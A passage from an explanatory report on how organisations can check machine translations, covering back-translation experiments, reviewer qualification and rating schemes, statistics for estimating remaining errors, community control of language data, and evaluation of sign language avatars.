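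Caution probably does not fully explain the results. In the selection above, physicians with back-translations were right most often about the most dangerous translation and less often about the moderate ones. Refusing sentences at random would not produce that pattern. Most likely, the back-translations exposed some serious errors and also made the physicians warier of everything.

Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on what happens after a refusal. If the sentence goes to a reviewer who answers within the hour, a few unnecessary refusals do little harm. In the experiment, the physicians had to assume that an interpreter had already explained the instructions, so refusing meant the patient went home with no written version of that sentence. The team also chose difficult sentences, and almost half the translations were inadequate. In ordinary use there would be many more good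 translations to refuse by mistake.

Physicians who had seen quality labels rated their confidence in using the tool in clinical work at 2.6 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.6 for those who had seen back-translations. A hospital that let its doctors choose might therefore end up with the labels, which missed more of the dangerous errors.

### Sharing public health advice in Spanish

Back-translation did better in an experiment by Ki and colleagues, which asked 73 English speakers whether to share Spanish COVID-19 guidance. Five bilingual judges rated half of the 20 translations good enough to share and half in need of a bilingual's review, so always giving the same answer would have produced an accuracy of 0.5. The table shows how participants did with each kind of help.

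| Help | Decision accuracy | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Confidence-weighted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question table (AskQE) | 0.765 | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.488 |
| Back-translation | 0.716 | 7.2% | 21.1% | 0.388 |
| Language model's explanation | 0.693 | 13.3% | 18.1% | 0.353 |
| Highlighted errors | 0.647 | 10.0% | 25.6% | 0.239 |

Over-reliance and under-reliance together account for nearly all the wrong final decisions. With question tables, they add up to about 23%, leaving accuracy at about 77%. Question tables did better than back-translation mainly because fewer people stuck with a wrong decision, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

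Every kind of help except the highlights significantly improved decisions. The highlights marked suspicious words in the Spanish, which participants could not read, and participants rated them the most mentally demanding kind of help. The explanations were easy to read and participants found them helpful, but they also led participants to abandon correct decisions more often. A fluent explanation can be wrong in the same way as the translation it describes. Ki and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to write the explanations, and a current model might do better.

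Before seeing any help, the group later given question tables had a confidence-weighted accuracy of 0.282, compared with 0.156 for the group later given highlights. Part of the final gap between these groups was therefore there from the start, but question tables still produced the larger gain.

Participants were clearly better at recognising good translations than bad ones, except in the group that saw the model's explanations. Deployers need the opposite, because someone who accepts a bad translation sends it to a reader, while someone who doubts a good one only asks for an unnecessary review. Even with question tables, people made the wrong decision on almost a quarter of the translations.

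The set-up of the Spanish experiment also favoured back-translation. The team used a language model to plant errors in human translations that were otherwise sound, then used Google Translate to translate them back. Google Translate had not made the errors itself, so it had no special tendency to reverse them. In the physicians' experiment, Google made the mistakes and also translated them back from Chinese. This may be why back-translation improved overall decisions in the Spanish experiment but not in the physicians' one. A hospital's situation is usually closer to the physicians'.

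### When the main effect is confidence

In an earlier experiment, Zouhar and colleagues studied people who can keep revising a message they write. They showed 52 English speakers screenshots of web forms, such as a hotel booking with a special request, and asked them to produce the message in Czech or Estonian. Depending on the task, they saw a back-translation, highlighted words that might cause trouble, suggested rewordings, some combination of these, or no help. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and native speakers later rated the translations, also on a five-point scale.

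Having a back-translation raised participants' confidence by 0.6 points but did not significantly improve the translations. Across all the tasks, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14. Average confidence was 4.15 when back-translation was the only help and 2.84 when highlights were the only help, though quality was almost the same (4.24 and 4.13).

Speed may also have affected confidence. Participants were about as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower one whose translations native speakers rated higher. The fast system let people try more versions of a message, which may have reassured them.

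Zouhar and colleagues compared earlier drafts with final messages and found a likely reason why rewriting achieved so little. When people could see only a back-translation, their rewriting made the translation match their English better, by 0.33 points on average, but it also moved their English away from the message they were supposed to send, by 0.24 points. Overall, the translation conveyed the intended message 0.10 points better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

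Some rewrites helped. One participant changed "English" to "English language", which stopped the system from translating it as "Englishman" in a sentence about teaching a son English. But another changed "has expired" to "is out of date", and the Czech then described an identity card as having become obsolete. A health office could make a worse mistake by cutting "unless your doctor tells you otherwise" from a sentence to make the back-translation look tidy. Staff who reword a text should compare the final back-translation with the original message as well as with their latest version.

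These results conflict with the later experiments less than they might seem to. Many of the messages were already well translated, which left little to improve, and nobody could reject a translation and ask for a reviewer. Back-translation may be more useful for deciding when to ask for help than for fixing a translation without help. But a deployer should not treat staff's greater confidence with a tool as evidence that it works.

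### Combining the checks

Quality scores and back-translation can miss different errors, so using both may help. Suppose the deployer of the 1,000 sentences adds a scoring program that flags 25 of the 50 faulty sentences and 95 of the good ones. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the deployer could expect these results:

| Send to a reviewer if flagged by | Sentences to review | Serious errors caught | Serious errors missed | False alarms |
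| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Back-translation | 135 | 40 | 10 | 95 |
| Quality score | 120 | 25 | 25 | 95 |
| Either | about 225 | 45 | 5 | about 180 |
| Both | about 30 | 20 | 30 | about 10 |

Reviewing every sentence that either check flags cuts the number of missed errors from ten, with back-translation alone, to five, but adds about 90 sentences to the reviewer's work. The estimate of five is optimistic, because ten will remain if the scoring program can detect only errors that back-translation already exposes. Reviewing only the sentences that both checks flag makes the flags more trustworthy but misses most of the errors, so it would be a bad rule for anything important.

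The deployer should decide in advance which mismatches always go to a reviewer. A good minimum is any changed dose, number, date, place or negation, and staff should not be able to skip the review because the overall score is high. Staff should see the original, the full back-translation and the question table before a program's verdict, so that they look for errors themselves. The Spanish experiment suggests that people abandon fewer correct decisions when they can compare the texts than when they are given a model's assessment.

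Reviewers need to read a large random sample of the passed sentences. In the example above, back-translation left errors in 1.2% of the sentences without flags, so a reviewer would need to read about 260 of them to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Checking 20 and finding no errors tells a clinic very little about how many errors remain in the rest.

The combined checks may be enough for a library notice, and they can also help the emergency office with its wildfire order. A back-translation takes seconds, and if "go north" comes back as "go south", staff can reword the sentence or replace it with an arrow on the map. Even if the back-translation shows no errors, the office has not verified the order, so only the emergency can justify publishing it.

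A clean back-translation is not enough reason to release a dosing leaflet or consent form without having a qualified reviewer check it, and it does not satisfy the US rule on critical health text.

Back-translation is weakest in the languages where deployers most need it. Language models translating from Dinka into English have invented whole medical conversations. An accurate Dinka sentence might therefore come back as invented English, and the deployer could not tell which step had failed. Back-translation may also miss output in the wrong language. If a program produces Amharic instead of Tigrinya, and the system translating it back detects the language automatically, the English may be perfect even though the patient receives a leaflet they can't read.

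A back-translation also cannot show whether the text is easy to read, suits the readers' dialect or sounds urgent enough, because the English is newly written and has its own tone. A stilted warning can come back as clear English, and only someone who reads the target language can tell the deployer how the translation sounds.

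## Review by qualified bilinguals and language communities

The easiest reviewer for a deployer to find is usually a colleague who speaks the language. A clinic might ask a receptionist who grew up speaking Spanish to check a discharge sheet between phone calls. The receptionist may do this well, but neither the receptionist nor the clinic has much basis for judging how good the check was.

### Why speaking the language is not enough

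Someone who learned a language from their parents may speak it fluently without ever having read a medical text in it. A reviewer who thinks the Spanish word "constipado" means "constipated", when it usually means having a cold, will confidently approve an instruction that uses it wrongly.

People are also poor judges of their own language ability. *Medical Interpreting in Primary Care* (2025) reports a study of 137 health centre employees who had grown up with Spanish. Their self-ratings in Spanish correlated at only 0.26 with their scores on a formal speaking test, and nothing they reported about themselves predicted how well they interpreted medical conversations before training. Of the 87 who finished a 40-hour course and the final test, 63 qualified as interpreters. Those with weaker Spanish were more likely to drop out, so the pass rate would probably have been lower if everyone had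 stayed. The study tested spoken interpreting, but a reviewer of leaflets also has to read well.

Many hospitals don't test their bilingual staff. *Experiences of NICU healthcare workers serving a high-risk population* describes a newborn intensive care unit where Spanish-speaking staff acted as the interpreters, but only three of the 17 were certified. A survey of children's cancer centres, *Clinical trial recruitment of people who speak languages other than English*, found that 44 of the 79 centres with bilingual staff on their teams had a process for certifying them. Ready-made tests exist for Spanish. *Language Concordance and Interpreter Use for Spanish-Preferring Patients* describes a network of California clinics that used one test for support staff and another for clinicians, who needed 80 out of 100 to pass.

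Experience doesn't replace training. *Primary Care Perceptions Among Spanish-Speaking Populations* cites a study by Flores and colleagues in which 2% of the errors made by interpreters with at least 100 hours of training could have had clinical consequences, compared with 12% for those with less training. Years of experience made less difference than hours of training.

Untrained reviewers also tend to be too lenient. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes a comparison across 11 languages in which crowd workers (people recruited online for small tasks) gave machine translations higher scores than professional translators did and corrected them very little. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, found that crowd workers rated one machine system above two human translations of Chinese news, while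 professionals ranked both human translations highest. A manager who asks a helpful colleague whether a translation is all right is therefore likely to be told that it is.

Professional translations can need correcting too. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, cites a project that had to correct professional translations of the FLORES test set in four African languages.

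### Checking a reviewer whose work you cannot read

A deployer who can't read Dinka can't read a reviewer's corrections to a Dinka translation either, but careful hiring helps. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes how professional translators for a study of Russian translations took an editing test that required fact-checking, then had an interview and training with worked examples. A hospital could copy this process for Russian, but it might not find anyone able to set and mark the test for Dinka.

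A deployer can give reviewers some test items in a language it reads. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs*, asked reviewers of many languages to score the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences alongside their real task. If the agreed average for these pairs was 3.0 and a reviewer's average was 3.2, the team subtracted 0.2 from that reviewer's other scores. A deployer could use 20 such pairs to find out whether a reviewer has understood the instructions and how strictly they score, but the pairs would not test the reviewer's knowledge of the other language, such as Dinka.

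To test whether a reviewer is comparing the texts, the deployer can seed the translation with known errors and count how many the reviewer marks. Staff who can't write the target language can alter the reviewer's copy of the English source instead. If they change 500 mg to 50 mg, a correct translation will no longer match the source, and a careful reviewer will object. Staff need to keep a list of these changes and restore the original before publishing. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) used 12 seeded checks per 100 segments (sentences or short passages). The evaluation tool in *Pearmut* (2026) lets an organiser use such an item as a tutorial, which reviewers must answer correctly before continuing, or as a silent check, whose result only the organiser sees.

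Even paid native speakers miss glaring errors. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) replaced parts of German translations with random words. In their English illustration, a sentence about postponing a meeting ends in "squirrels tense". Reviewers marked the planted errors 76% of the time with one rating scheme and 56% with a simpler one. Some probably noticed the errors without marking them, because with the simpler scheme 86% of the damaged translations scored lower than the originals. A wrong dose is harder to spot than random words, so a deployer testing its reviewers should plant the kinds of error it fears.

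Having two people review the text separately provides another check. For *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, the team usually had three people score each sentence from 1 to 5 and looked for gaps of two points or more. Most deliveries had such gaps in about 2% of rows, and the team returned any delivery with significantly more than 3%. It also looked for reviewers whose scores matched so exactly that one might have copied the other. A deployer can run these checks in a spreadsheet without knowing the language.

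When two reviewers disagree, a third qualified person should read both sets of comments and decide, giving reasons in the deployer's language. *Omnilingual MT* instead took the median of three reviewers' scores. That is reasonable for comparing translation systems but dangerous for a leaflet, because if two reviewers give a sentence 5 and the third notices a wrong dose and gives it 2, the median is still 5. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) tested another option, in which reviewers revise existing marks, either their own or someone else's. This improved the ratings, but a reviewer who has seen a colleague's marks no longer provides an independent check.

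**Tests with readers** can catch errors that reviewers miss and show whether people understand an accurate text. Freitag and colleagues mention two methods that researchers have used. In one, readers answer questions about the translation. In the other, readers fill in words removed from a trusted translation, using the machine's version as a hint, so this method requires a trusted translation.

A pharmacy could test its label by giving several Somali readers the label and some sweets, and asking them to lay out one day's doses. If they put two in the morning pile and none in the evening pile, the pharmacist can see that something is wrong without knowing any Somali. The readers should not already take the drug, since they might answer from memory. For anything people can't act out, the pharmacy would need a qualified interpreter to interpret the questions and answers.

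### Rating schemes

An adequacy scale gives each translated sentence a single score for how well it keeps the original's meaning. Licht and colleagues developed XSTS, a five-point scale designed partly for low-resource languages, and explained it to reviewers with example pairs of English sentences.

| Score | What it means | Example of a difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Little in common, or a different topic | playing the violin / listening to the guitar |
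| 2 | Important information is different or missing | flew out of the nest / flew into the nest |
| 3 | Mostly equivalent, with unimportant differences | a rainy Tuesday morning / a Tuesday morning |
| 4 | Nearly equivalent, apart from tone or emphasis | call / call now |
| 5 | Equivalent in meaning and style | "What's up yu'all?" / "Howdy guys!" |

Some of these rules don't suit a deployer. An evacuation order missing the word "now" could still score 4, while naming the wrong bookshop scores 2, the same as reversing an instruction. *Omnilingual MT* extended the scale to also penalize the wrong level of formality and sentences that don't fit the rest of the paragraph. It combined sentence scores using the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight. Four sentences scoring 5, 5, 5 and 1 have an ordinary average of 4 but a harmonic mean of 2.5. A deployer should still look at a leaflet's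 worst sentence before releasing it.

With an error typology, reviewers mark and classify each error. The best known is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the source of the points that some scoring programs deduct. In the version Freitag and colleagues used, reviewers label each error as a problem of accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or local conventions, and as major, minor or neutral. A segment too garbled to analyse loses 25 points, as much as five major errors. The team left out the "critical" level found in many MQM schemes because what counts as critical depends on the context. A hospital knows its context, so it should restore that level, define it as a serious error, and hold any document that contains a critical error.

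MQM takes skill and time. Kocmi and colleagues paid MQM specialists twice the usual hourly rate, and estimated that a segment can cost up to about ten times as much as with simple scoring. In their alternative, Error Span Annotation, reviewers mark errors as major or minor without classifying them by type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. This took a median of 29 seconds per paragraph, compared with 38 for MQM. For a small language with no MQM specialists, this method or XSTS with written comments is more realistic.

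Software can suggest errors for reviewers to accept or reject. Almaghout and colleagues cite an experiment in which reviewers marked 1.6 errors per segment with suggestions and 0.5 without. However, reviewers may stop looking for errors the software didn't suggest. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* tested for this by planting errors and leaving them out of the suggestions, and a deployer that uses such software should do the same.

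### What agreement between reviewers shows

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative score means systematic disagreement. Under a common rule, tentative conclusions require a score above 0.667. Almaghout and colleagues found that human reviewers scored below this for nearly all the language pairs and kinds of text in the study, with remarkably low agreement for Maasai. The researchers suggest that the rule may be too strict for judging translations.

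Agreement between reviewers depends heavily on the rating scheme. *Omnilingual MT* compares three schemes on the same translations and reports average agreement of 0.80 with its extended scale, 0.57 with XSTS and 0.44 with a simplified form of MQM. Agreement of 0.5 could therefore mean that the reviewers are poor or that the scheme requires fine distinctions. A scheme can also produce high agreement by leaving out hard questions.

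Reviewers often notice the same problem but disagree about how serious it is. In *LQM* (2026), pairs of reviewers usually marked overlapping text, with an overlap score of 0.82 out of 1. Their agreement on severity was only 0.43, measured by kappa, which corrects for chance. A deployer needs closer agreement than this, because whether a leaflet can go out depends on how severe its errors are. Written examples of serious errors from the deployer's own documents should help reviewers agree.

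High agreement among reviewers may only mean the output is obviously bad. Reviewers of the Egyptian Arabic translations in the 2025 WMT contest agreed closely (alpha above 0.90) because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic and reviewers gave them zero. Low agreement may mean most translations are decent, as with the two Zulu raters mentioned earlier.

One reviewer's clean report is weak evidence that a translation has no errors, because even professionals using the same scheme can differ greatly in thoroughness. When Kocmi and colleagues repeated an earlier MQM evaluation with new specialists, the new group marked 0.53 errors per segment, compared with the original group's 3.37 in the same translations. Specialists who repeated their own work two months later marked overlapping errors in only about 29% of cases.

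Measuring agreement also can't show which reviewer is right. For Hindi and Thai, Almaghout and colleagues found that two rounds of human review agreed no better than chance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed much more closely with one round than the other. They took this as a sign that one round had problems. A deployer could use a language model in the same way to decide whose work a third person should examine first, but not to settle the dispute. Sometimes both reviewers are right, because speakers from different regions or generations use different words. Marivate warns that treating such disagreement as noise and averaging it out hides real variation in the language.

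### Estimating the errors that remain

If a qualified reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen sentences and finds no serious errors, the error rate could still be about 1%, as noted earlier. That figure comes from the chance of a clean sample, (1 − p)^300, where p is the probability that a sentence contains a serious error. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is given by:

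(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If a reviewer checks 300 sentences and finds no serious errors, the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 1%, which is approximately 3 divided by the number of sentences. If the reviewer finds one serious error, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random, that errors occur independently, and that the reviewer catches every error. To draw a random sample, staff number all the sentences and let a computer choose. The bound doesn't apply if the vendor picks the documents, or if the clinic later starts translating a different kind of text. If the reviewer catches only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles to about 2%.

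Clustering can weaken the result much more. If the 300 sentences come from 15 complete discharge sheets and the reviewer finds no serious errors, up to about 18% of all sheets could still contain one. In the extreme case where every sentence in an affected sheet is wrong, up to about 18% of sentences could be wrong. Taking one sentence from each of 300 sheets gives a better estimate of the share of sentences with serious errors, though the reviewer should see the surrounding text.

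Two independent reviewers can also provide an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 serious errors in a set of leaflets, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors, which suggests that the second reviewer catches about half of all errors. If 10 errors are half of the total, the total is 20:

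estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different errors (12 + 10 − 6), so about 4 remain unseen.

With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. An overlap of 4 would have suggested 12 unseen errors, and an overlap of 8 only 1. The method also assumes that the reviewers worked separately. If they compared notes and ended up with 9 errors in common, the estimated total would be about 13, the number they found, and the leaflets would appear to have no unseen errors.

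The least realistic assumption is that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose the leaflets contain 9 obvious errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 30 subtle ones, which each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds about 10 errors, and about 6 of these are found by both. The formula then gives an estimate of about 3 unseen errors, when the true number is about 25. An error that neither reviewer could recognise, such as a wrong drug term that both believe is correct, doesn't affect the estimate.

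Other failures make the estimate too high. If one reviewer concentrates on numbers and the other on grammar, they will find few of the same errors, and the formula will overestimate how many remain. The estimate will also be too high if a reviewer lists matters of taste as serious errors, so the deployer should have the third reviewer remove false errors before doing the calculation. The deployer can hold the leaflets if the estimate is high, but should not publish them just because it is low.

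### When speakers decide

Community validation lets speakers of a language choose the dialect and spelling, settle disputed terms, decide which uses of machine output are acceptable, and stop a release. A proofreader can correct a leaflet's wording but usually has no say over which dialect it uses or whether it should go out. Deaf people have a similar claim to make these decisions about machine signing. Without the power to stop a release, reviewers have to take their objections to a manager who can't read the text and may have a deadline to meet.

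Speakers can help without having this authority. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) reports that Kikuyu speakers helped developers tell legitimate accent marks from corrupted spelling, and that a Kalenjin speaker confirmed that tags such as "(pause)" in the transcripts were not spoken words. Without this help, the developers would have had to guess. But the developers kept control of the project, and the paper acknowledges that this kind of review does not replace broad community governance.

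*Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a translation project that a community in Papua New Guinea runs for Hula, a language with about 10,000 speakers. The project grew out of a WhatsApp group whose members wondered whether AI could speed up Bible translation. Members translate English sentences, and the group's administrators review the results for clarity, consistency and cultural appropriateness. Reviewers send problems back with comments instead of simply rejecting the work. So far, 77 translators and 4 reviewers have produced more than 12,000 sentence pairs, and the technology has cost less than $20.

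Reviewers approved 91% of the sentences at the first attempt. This could mean that the translators were good or that the reviewers were lenient, and Olewale and colleagues report no outside check. The project collects human translations to train a future system, so it has not yet tested whether the community can control machine output. It shows that a very small language community can organise its own large-scale review.

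Olewale and colleagues sort projects into five levels of community involvement, depending on who started the project, who designs it, who runs it and who controls the data. At the lowest level, outsiders consult speakers but do everything else themselves. At the highest, the community does all four, as with Hula. A hospital that sends a finished leaflet to a local association for comments is near the lowest level, even if it calls this community review.

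Masakhane, a network founded by African researchers, works on a much larger scale. According to Olewale and colleagues, it has produced translation datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 African languages. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) describes its approach as treating speakers as experts who help define the problems, instead of as sources of data. Marivate argues that Masakhane showed that involving native speakers at every stage is technically as well as ethically necessary. Marivate co-wrote the network's 2020 paper and is therefore an insider, but this view fits the evidence from Tigrinya and Greenlandic of what happens when nobody who knows the language checks the text.

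### Shortages, pay and representation

Many languages have too few qualified people to do all this. Marivate counts fewer than 80 of Africa's 2,144 languages in any language-technology benchmark, and argues that the ability to build systems has grown faster than the supply of people who can evaluate them. If a county has only two qualified Dinka reviewers, it can't have separate translators, reviewers and an adjudicator for every leaflet. It should reserve its reviewers for high-stakes texts and publish fewer documents.

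Qualified reviewers are scarce, and they often work unpaid. *Multilingualism in mental health care* notes that hospitals ask multilingual staff to interpret without training, pay or any mention of the work in their contracts, and that this interrupts their main jobs. In the Texas newborn unit, nurses took over colleagues' tasks in exchange for their interpreting. The Hula project pays village translators 0.10 kina per sentence from a fund that speakers in the cities contribute to. At that rate, the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina. Community members may consider this fair pay for a shared project, but a hospital should pay professional rates, even when the reviewer decides the leaflet can't be used.

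Members of a community may also disagree about which words to use. The Hula reviewers noticed many words borrowed from Tok Pisin, a national language, such as "ketolo" for kettle and "lamepa" for lamp. An elder might prefer an older word that teenagers don't know. A clinic can test a translation with readers to learn which word its patients understand. That won't settle which word speakers ought to use, but the clinic can sometimes print both.

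It can be hard to know who may speak for a community. In one test of *IKTRACE* (2026), a tool that finds Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, three experts who worked closely with Indigenous communities judged 78% of the items useful for community access. The project left validation by the communities for later. The experts' approval is informative, but it is not the communities' consent. Marivate adds that online projects can rely too heavily on emigrants and people with good internet access. This would be a serious problem for an aid agency in South Sudan, but less so for a hospital in Minneapolis, whose Dinka-speaking patients are themselves emigrants.

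The county office won't have time to convene a committee during an emergency, so it can ask speakers to settle some questions when it has its standard wildfire orders translated. They can agree on which dialect to use, who may approve a new message at night, and when the office may publish without approval because it can't reach any of them.

### Who owns the corrections

A reviewer who corrects a machine translation creates a new pair of source and translated sentences. If the contract doesn't cover these corrections, the vendor may be able to keep them and train its next product on them. After Typhoon Halong struck Alaska in 2025, a company that combines AI with human translators advertised for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq speakers. Local translators and legal experts asked how accurate the results would be and who would control the cultural knowledge that speakers supplied (KYUK, *Halong highlights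 questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages*). The US disaster agency would not say whether it was working with the company.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed, and kept control of those recordings. It wrote a licence based on kaitiakitanga, or guardianship. Under this principle, the broadcaster looks after the recordings on behalf of the people they came from, and others may use them only in ways that benefit Māori. Marivate lists kaitiakitanga among several frameworks that let communities decide how others use their language data, and notes that setting them up takes time and trust.

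Developers may leave out a language whose data they can't freely use, and its speakers may then have worse tools. The Hula community is collecting sentences because it wants a translation system. A community that owns its data can license it to a health service and still refuse an advertising company.

Before the first reviewer starts work, the deployer should have a contract that states who owns the corrected text, whether the vendor may train on it, what the reviewers and their community receive, and whether they can withdraw the text later. Deleting a sentence from a database does not remove what a model has already learned from it, so the community needs to be able to refuse a use before training begins.

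## Machine sign language

Most of the checks described so far depend on text. Sign languages have no written form in everyday use, so a manager who buys a signing avatar (an animated figure that signs) gets only a video. Deaf signers have to judge it, and some of them will think the manager should have hired a person instead.

### How sign languages carry meaning

More than 200 sign languages exist, and none is a signed version of a spoken language. British Sign Language (BSL) has its own grammar and, as the British Deaf Association (2025) points out in a discussion paper on AI, is unrelated to American Sign Language (ASL). An avatar that signs ASL is therefore of little use to BSL users at a station in Leeds. Signs also vary within a language by region and age, and Atwell, Bragg and colleagues (2025), in *Nothing about us without us*, note that Black signers in the United States often use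 a distinct dialect.

A speaker produces one word after another, but a signer can express several parts of a sentence at once. While the hands sign "you take tablets", raised eyebrows can make it a question and a headshake can make it negative. If an avatar copies the hands correctly but keeps its head still, a patient could see an instruction to take tablets they were supposed to avoid.

Signers also use the space in front of them. A signer can place Mary on the left and John on the right, then move the sign for "give" from one to the other. *SiLVERScore* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which software gets the direction wrong and turns "Mary gave John a book" into "John gave Mary a book". Gaze matters too. *The Iterative Development and Evaluation Framework for Kazakh-Russian Signing Avatars* (Imashev and Alizadeh, 2026) reports that deaf viewers noticed one avatar's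 eyes pointing slightly down. Combined with its side-to-side head movements, this could look like avoiding the conversation or even disrespect.

### How software generates signing

The open system sign.mt uses the older method of joining clips from a sign dictionary. It first turns the text into glosses, the written labels for signs, by reordering the words by rule and dropping some. "The hospital bus is not running" might become HOSPITAL BUS RUN NOT, and the system would then join the four matching clips.

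A row of labels cannot represent things that happen at the same time, such as a facial expression over a whole phrase. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of China's AI Sign Language Interpreters* (Sixth Tone, 2025), a deaf researcher describes testing the main Chinese avatars, which generally rely on such labels. The avatars did well when the Chinese and signed sentences had a similar word order, but struggled with simple sentences about position or simultaneous action, such as "fish are swimming in water".

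The dictionary may also lack a sign for a word. The first version of sign.mt spelled out such words with the finger alphabet, which deaf raters found so tedious that Jiang and colleagues switched to a version that omits them. Viewers preferred the new version, but a deployer should be wary of it because an omitted word could be the name of a drug.

Software that predicts body positions directly could in principle learn the face, the gaze and the use of space, since the recordings it learns from contain all of them. In practice, it tends to blur them. Suppose that after some phrase, half the signers in the training data raise a hand to height a and half to height b. Software that minimises its average squared error will predict the height m that makes this sum smallest:

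½(m − a)² + ½(m − b)², which is smallest at m = (a + b)/2

When a system trained with squared error is unsure which of two signs to make, its best guess is a position between them. If one sign belongs at the forehead and the other at the chest, that position is near the chin, where the hand may be making a different sign or none at all. Jiang and colleagues trained a system called Sockeye with squared error, and deaf evaluators rated it very poorly.

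An and colleagues trained SignFLIP, the much more ambitious 2026 system described earlier, on more than 600,000 pairs of signing and text. When they translated its output back into text, it had BLEU scores of 7.10 for ASL and 9.75 for Chinese Sign Language, roughly double those of the best earlier system they retrained for comparison. Two professional signers also rated 15 generated samples from 1 to 5, giving average scores of 1.69 for meaning and 1.94 for quality of movement. Recorded human signing, also reduced to moving points, scored 3.48 and 3.44.

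Two raters and 15 samples are too few to measure SignFLIP precisely, but the gap is large. An and colleagues also report that the hands still move too little and drift towards average positions, despite the training penalties. The moderate scores for human movement suggest that a figure made of 69 points may be hard to understand even when a person produced the signing.

### Automatic checks on signing

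The most direct check measures how far the generated body is from a human signer's body. If p is the position of a point on the generated figure, r is the position of the same point on the human, and the video has T frames with K points each, then:

distance = (1/TK) × Σ |p − r|

This comparison needs a reference recording of a human signing the same sentence, so a deployer can't use it on new announcements. It also penalises a correct translation that uses different signs from the reference. A slower signer would look wrong in nearly every frame, so many programs first apply dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the two recordings until similar movements line up.

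Seemingly trivial details of a distance measure greatly affect its results. Jiang and colleagues tested measures by using each one to find clips of the same ASL sign as a sample clip among unrelated ones. Measures from earlier research achieved an average precision of 26% to 27%. A version that compared only the hands and handled missing points differently reached 55%, but a hands-only measure cannot detect a missing headshake.

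An embedding check converts signing into a vector, as COMET does with sentences, and compares it with the vector of another clip or of the text. SignCLIP, an embedding model, reached 91% on the same search after extra training on ASL. It was much less useful for whole sentences, possibly because one vector cannot hold everything in a ten-second clip.

Back-translation turns the signing into text, which staff can compare with the original as they would for a leaflet. But the programs that read signing are prone to producing fluent text that misrepresents it, as Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) note in *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*. The scores applied to that text also have faults. When the team paraphrased the output of the best system in the study, its BLEU score fell from 28.2 to 12.7. Scores from language models were less affected by paraphrasing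 but penalised small inventions in fluent text too lightly.

Those tests used German weather forecasts, which are unusually easy to translate because forecasters repeat the same phrases. De Meulder, Van Landuyt and Omardeen (2024), in *Lessons in co-creation*, warn that research on weather forecasts has made sign language translation look highly successful, and that quality drops sharply on news or general conversation. A check that works on weather forecasts may therefore fail on hospital announcements.

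Back-translation can also produce a likelihood. Instead of writing its own translation, the program calculates how probable the original text is, given the signing:

log P(text | signing) = log P(word 1 | signing) + log P(word 2 | word 1, signing) + …

A value closer to zero is better. This measure avoids comparing two differently worded sentences, and it uses text the deployer already has. But a common phrase such as "please wait here" may get a good value whatever the avatar does. A deployer could check for this by calculating the likelihood of the same text with an unrelated clip. If the value hardly changes, the signing contributed little to it.

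### What deaf raters thought of the same signing

Jiang and colleagues compared these checks with the judgements of 13 native deaf signers, seven of whom used Swiss German Sign Language, two French and four Italian. The raters received instructions in their own sign languages, then gave 2,650 clips a total of 11,471 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. Some clips showed human signing as moving points, so the raters could not use the signer's appearance to tell it from generated signing.

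| Signing | Deaf raters | BLEU after back-translation | SignCLIP match with the text | Frame-by-frame distance (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 77 | 15.1 | 74.2 | not applicable |
| sign.mt, second version | 30 | 6.9 | 76.5 | 1.65 |
| sign.mt, first version | 22 | 3.5 | 75.6 | 0.60 |
| Sockeye | 5 | 3.4 | 72.4 | 0.29 |

Sockeye and the first version of sign.mt had about the same BLEU score, although raters scored them 5 and 22 respectively. Human signing had a BLEU score of only 15, which would be poor for a text translation. Both versions of sign.mt scored higher than the humans on SignCLIP. Sockeye ranked first on the distance measure, probably because a body that stays near its average position is never very far from the right one.

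A vendor could therefore truthfully quote a score on which its avatar beats human signers. That score would mean little, since even the better version of sign.mt received ratings less than half as high as the humans' ratings. These are research systems, and a commercial avatar limited to a few phrases might do much better, but its buyer would need ratings from deaf signers to know.

The team also calculated how well each check's scores matched the average human rating of each clip. In this table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The last row compares the raters with one another.

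| Check | Needs human signing to compare with | All systems together | Within sign.mt, second version | Within Sockeye |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier frame-by-frame distance | yes | −0.41 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Tuned distance, hands only | yes | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| SignCLIP, signing against text | no | 0.27 | −0.19 | −0.27 |
| Back-translation, BLEU | no | 0.21 | 0.20 | −0.07 |
| Back-translation, likelihood | no | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
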